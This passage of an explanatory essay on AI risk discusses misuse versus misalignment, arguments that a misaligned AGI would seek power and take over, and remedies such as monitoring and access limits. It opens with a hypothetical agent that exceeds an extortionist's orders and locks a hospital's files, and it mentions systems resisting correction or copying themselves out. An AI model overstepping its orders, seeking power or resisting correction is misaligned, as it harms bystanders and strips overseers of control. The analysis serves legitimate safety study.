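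In the last case, an extortionist tells his AI agent to lock the files of one accounting firm and leave everyone else alone. The agent finds the firm's login details for the network of a client, a hospital, and locks the hospital's files too. The extortionist is alarmed because an attack on a hospital will bring far more police attention.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes how an agent could slip in this way. In its experiments, agents with legitimate, solvable tasks committed substantial violations only when their constraints had degraded and an unsafe action was also available. The experiments did not involve criminals, but there is no obvious reason why an extortionist's order to spare the neighbours would last any better than an honest user's constraints.

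Formal definitions fit this case awkwardly. *The Shadow Self* (2026) sorts situations into benign and malicious ones before it separates misuse from misalignment. A situation is malicious if any part of it, such as the request, involves malicious intent, so the damage to the hospital would count as misuse even though the extortionist had forbidden it. One of Krueger's readers would call it an accident, as he does the case of a would-be dictator who can't control his AI, because the dictator's aims make no difference to what happens. In the extortion case the aims did make a difference, since the accounting firm suffered exactly what the extortionist intended.

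It is simpler to classify each harm separately. The attack on the firm was misuse, and the attack on the hospital was an agent exceeding its orders. The incident as a whole doesn't fit either category alone, which is a problem for any database that gives each incident a single label. Training agents to stay within their orders would have protected the hospital, but it would also have given the extortionist a more dependable tool.

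### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine that problem on a much larger scale, in future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, which they call artificial general intelligence (AGI). If such a system is misaligned, it might take control from humanity. If it is aligned, its operators could use it to cause a catastrophe, as Friederich feared. Misuse on that scale seems to require some alignment, because nobody can carry out a long plan through a system that doesn't reliably do what they want.

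Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the claim that a misaligned AGI would seek power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may serve a goal no better than a moderate amount, and that seeking it has drawbacks. Specialised work towards the goal might also be more effective than seeking power in general. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system might be able to disempower people with very little effort. It could also seek power while doing specialised work, just as people drink water to stay alive and still look after their health in other ways. They add that more power would always help with a goal that has no limit, such as maximising pleasure, unlike one that is soon satisfied, such as having fun tonight.

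The other objection is that AGI might not pursue one consistent goal. Reinforcement learning may instead produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that any system that deserves to be called AGI would almost certainly be able to do it, and would then see the value of power. Habits could also favour power without any plan, as they perhaps do in some people.

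These replies show that takeover is a serious possibility, not that it is likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, and say that the argument would need extensive evidence to establish. They also concede that a misaligned system might be less inclined to take over if it had limited goals or lacked consistent ones. Takeover and misuse therefore do not form a strict dilemma.

The link between alignment and misuse is not strict either. It depends on whom the system is aligned with, as their answer to Friederich showed, and on how well it is aligned. Engineers might align a system enough to prevent a takeover but too little for elaborate misuse, or enough to allow misuse but too little to prevent a takeover. The link also depends on whether alignment lasts. A system is statically aligned if its goals match its operators' current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals still match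 when theirs change. A statically aligned system is less useful for a long campaign of misuse because it may stop cooperating when its operators' goals change. It may also become misaligned for the same reason.

In practice, however, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current methods plausibly increase the risk of misuse. Training on human feedback can teach a model to refuse, but it also makes the model more useful to people with bad intentions, and the same method can teach it to obey them. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, which trains a model on feedback from another model applying written principles, acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering, which inserts patterns into a model's internal activity, can make a model either more or less honest.

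The danger depends on who can use a method. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try a jailbreak, but retraining requires more access, and changing a model's internal activity requires more still. Designers have all of this access, and so does anyone else once a company publishes the weights. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that methods for stopping a model from explaining how to make a weapon would work equally well for a government that wanted to stop it from discussing a massacre.

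The philosopher Inchul Yum went further in 2024, arguing that alignment does more harm than good overall because making AI easier to control also makes it easier for malicious people to control. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that Yum should have compared how much alignment changes each outcome. Many of the good and bad effects of aligned AI that Yum lists, such as cancer detection and surveillance, would come from general progress in AI whether or not anyone solved alignment. Yum's list also omits the disaster that alignment is meant to prevent.

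Suppose, with invented numbers, that without alignment work there is a 10 per cent chance of a takeover and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophic misuse. If the two are equally bad and can't both happen, the total risk is 12 per cent. If alignment work cut the chance of takeover to 4 per cent but raised the chance of misuse to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 9 per cent. If it raised the chance of misuse to 9 per cent instead, the total would rise to 13 per cent and the work would do net harm. Nobody has measured these quantities. Kirk-Giannini's argument shows what Yum would need to establish, but it doesn't show that alignment work reduces the total risk.

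Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that how much the risk of misuse rises as the risk of misalignment falls depends on the methods engineers choose and on who controls the systems, because alignment does not by definition make misuse likely. They add that alignment could still be worth having even if it always increased the risk of misuse.

### Which remedies help with both dangers

Some remedies reduce one danger without increasing the other, while others involve a trade.

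| Remedy | Effect on misalignment | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Less racing between developers, outside assessment, clear liability | Helps | Helps |
| Monitoring, and limits on what an agent can reach | Helps | Helps |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Helps if a system tries to copy itself out | Helps |
| Checking who customers are | Little effect | Helps |
| Building systems that accept correction | Helps | Can make it worse |
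| Building systems whose goals are hard to change | Can make it worse | Helps |
| Publishing model weights | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call measures that don't trade one danger for the other "uniform improvements", and find most of them in law and policy. A company in a race has reason to skimp on precautions against both criminals and its own AI agents, so slowing the race should help with both. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain why slowing a race is hard. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from them. Each side could say the same, and neither can safely hold back unless it can check that the other is holding back too.

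Security measures against the two kinds of harm also overlap, as Ngo argued. Shah and colleagues would treat a possibly misaligned system as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does. Access controls that keep a criminal's agent out of a hospital's network will also keep out an honest user's agent that has exceeded its task. However, monitoring every user gives a lot of information and power to the company or government that does it, so it is a poor defence against misuse by them.

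The clearest trade-off is over whether a system should let people change its goals. Engineers want it to accept correction because they may have given it the wrong goals, but a system that accepts any correction will also accept one from a dictator or a thief. A system that holds on to its goals would resist them, along with engineers trying to fix their own mistake. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore see research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable in unusual conditions, as promising but not free of risk. A partial answer is to let only certain people make corrections and require several of them to agree, though this doesn't help if those people are the ones misusing the system.

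Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because the answer depends on which malicious people matter most. It lets independent researchers study the model and makes it harder for a few companies to hold all the power, but it also lets anyone remove the safety training. Ngo gives the example of biological weapons. Someone worried about terrorists would want to keep capable models out of circulation. Someone worried about states, which will have such models anyway, might want them published so that defenders could use them too.

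Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would put more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones, since new laws rarely make AI systems easier to misuse. They expect social measures to do more against misuse than against a sudden AI takeover, because courts and regulators could do little about a system already powerful enough to ignore them. If people lost control gradually, by handing over one decision after another to keep up with competitors, institutions would have time to intervene.
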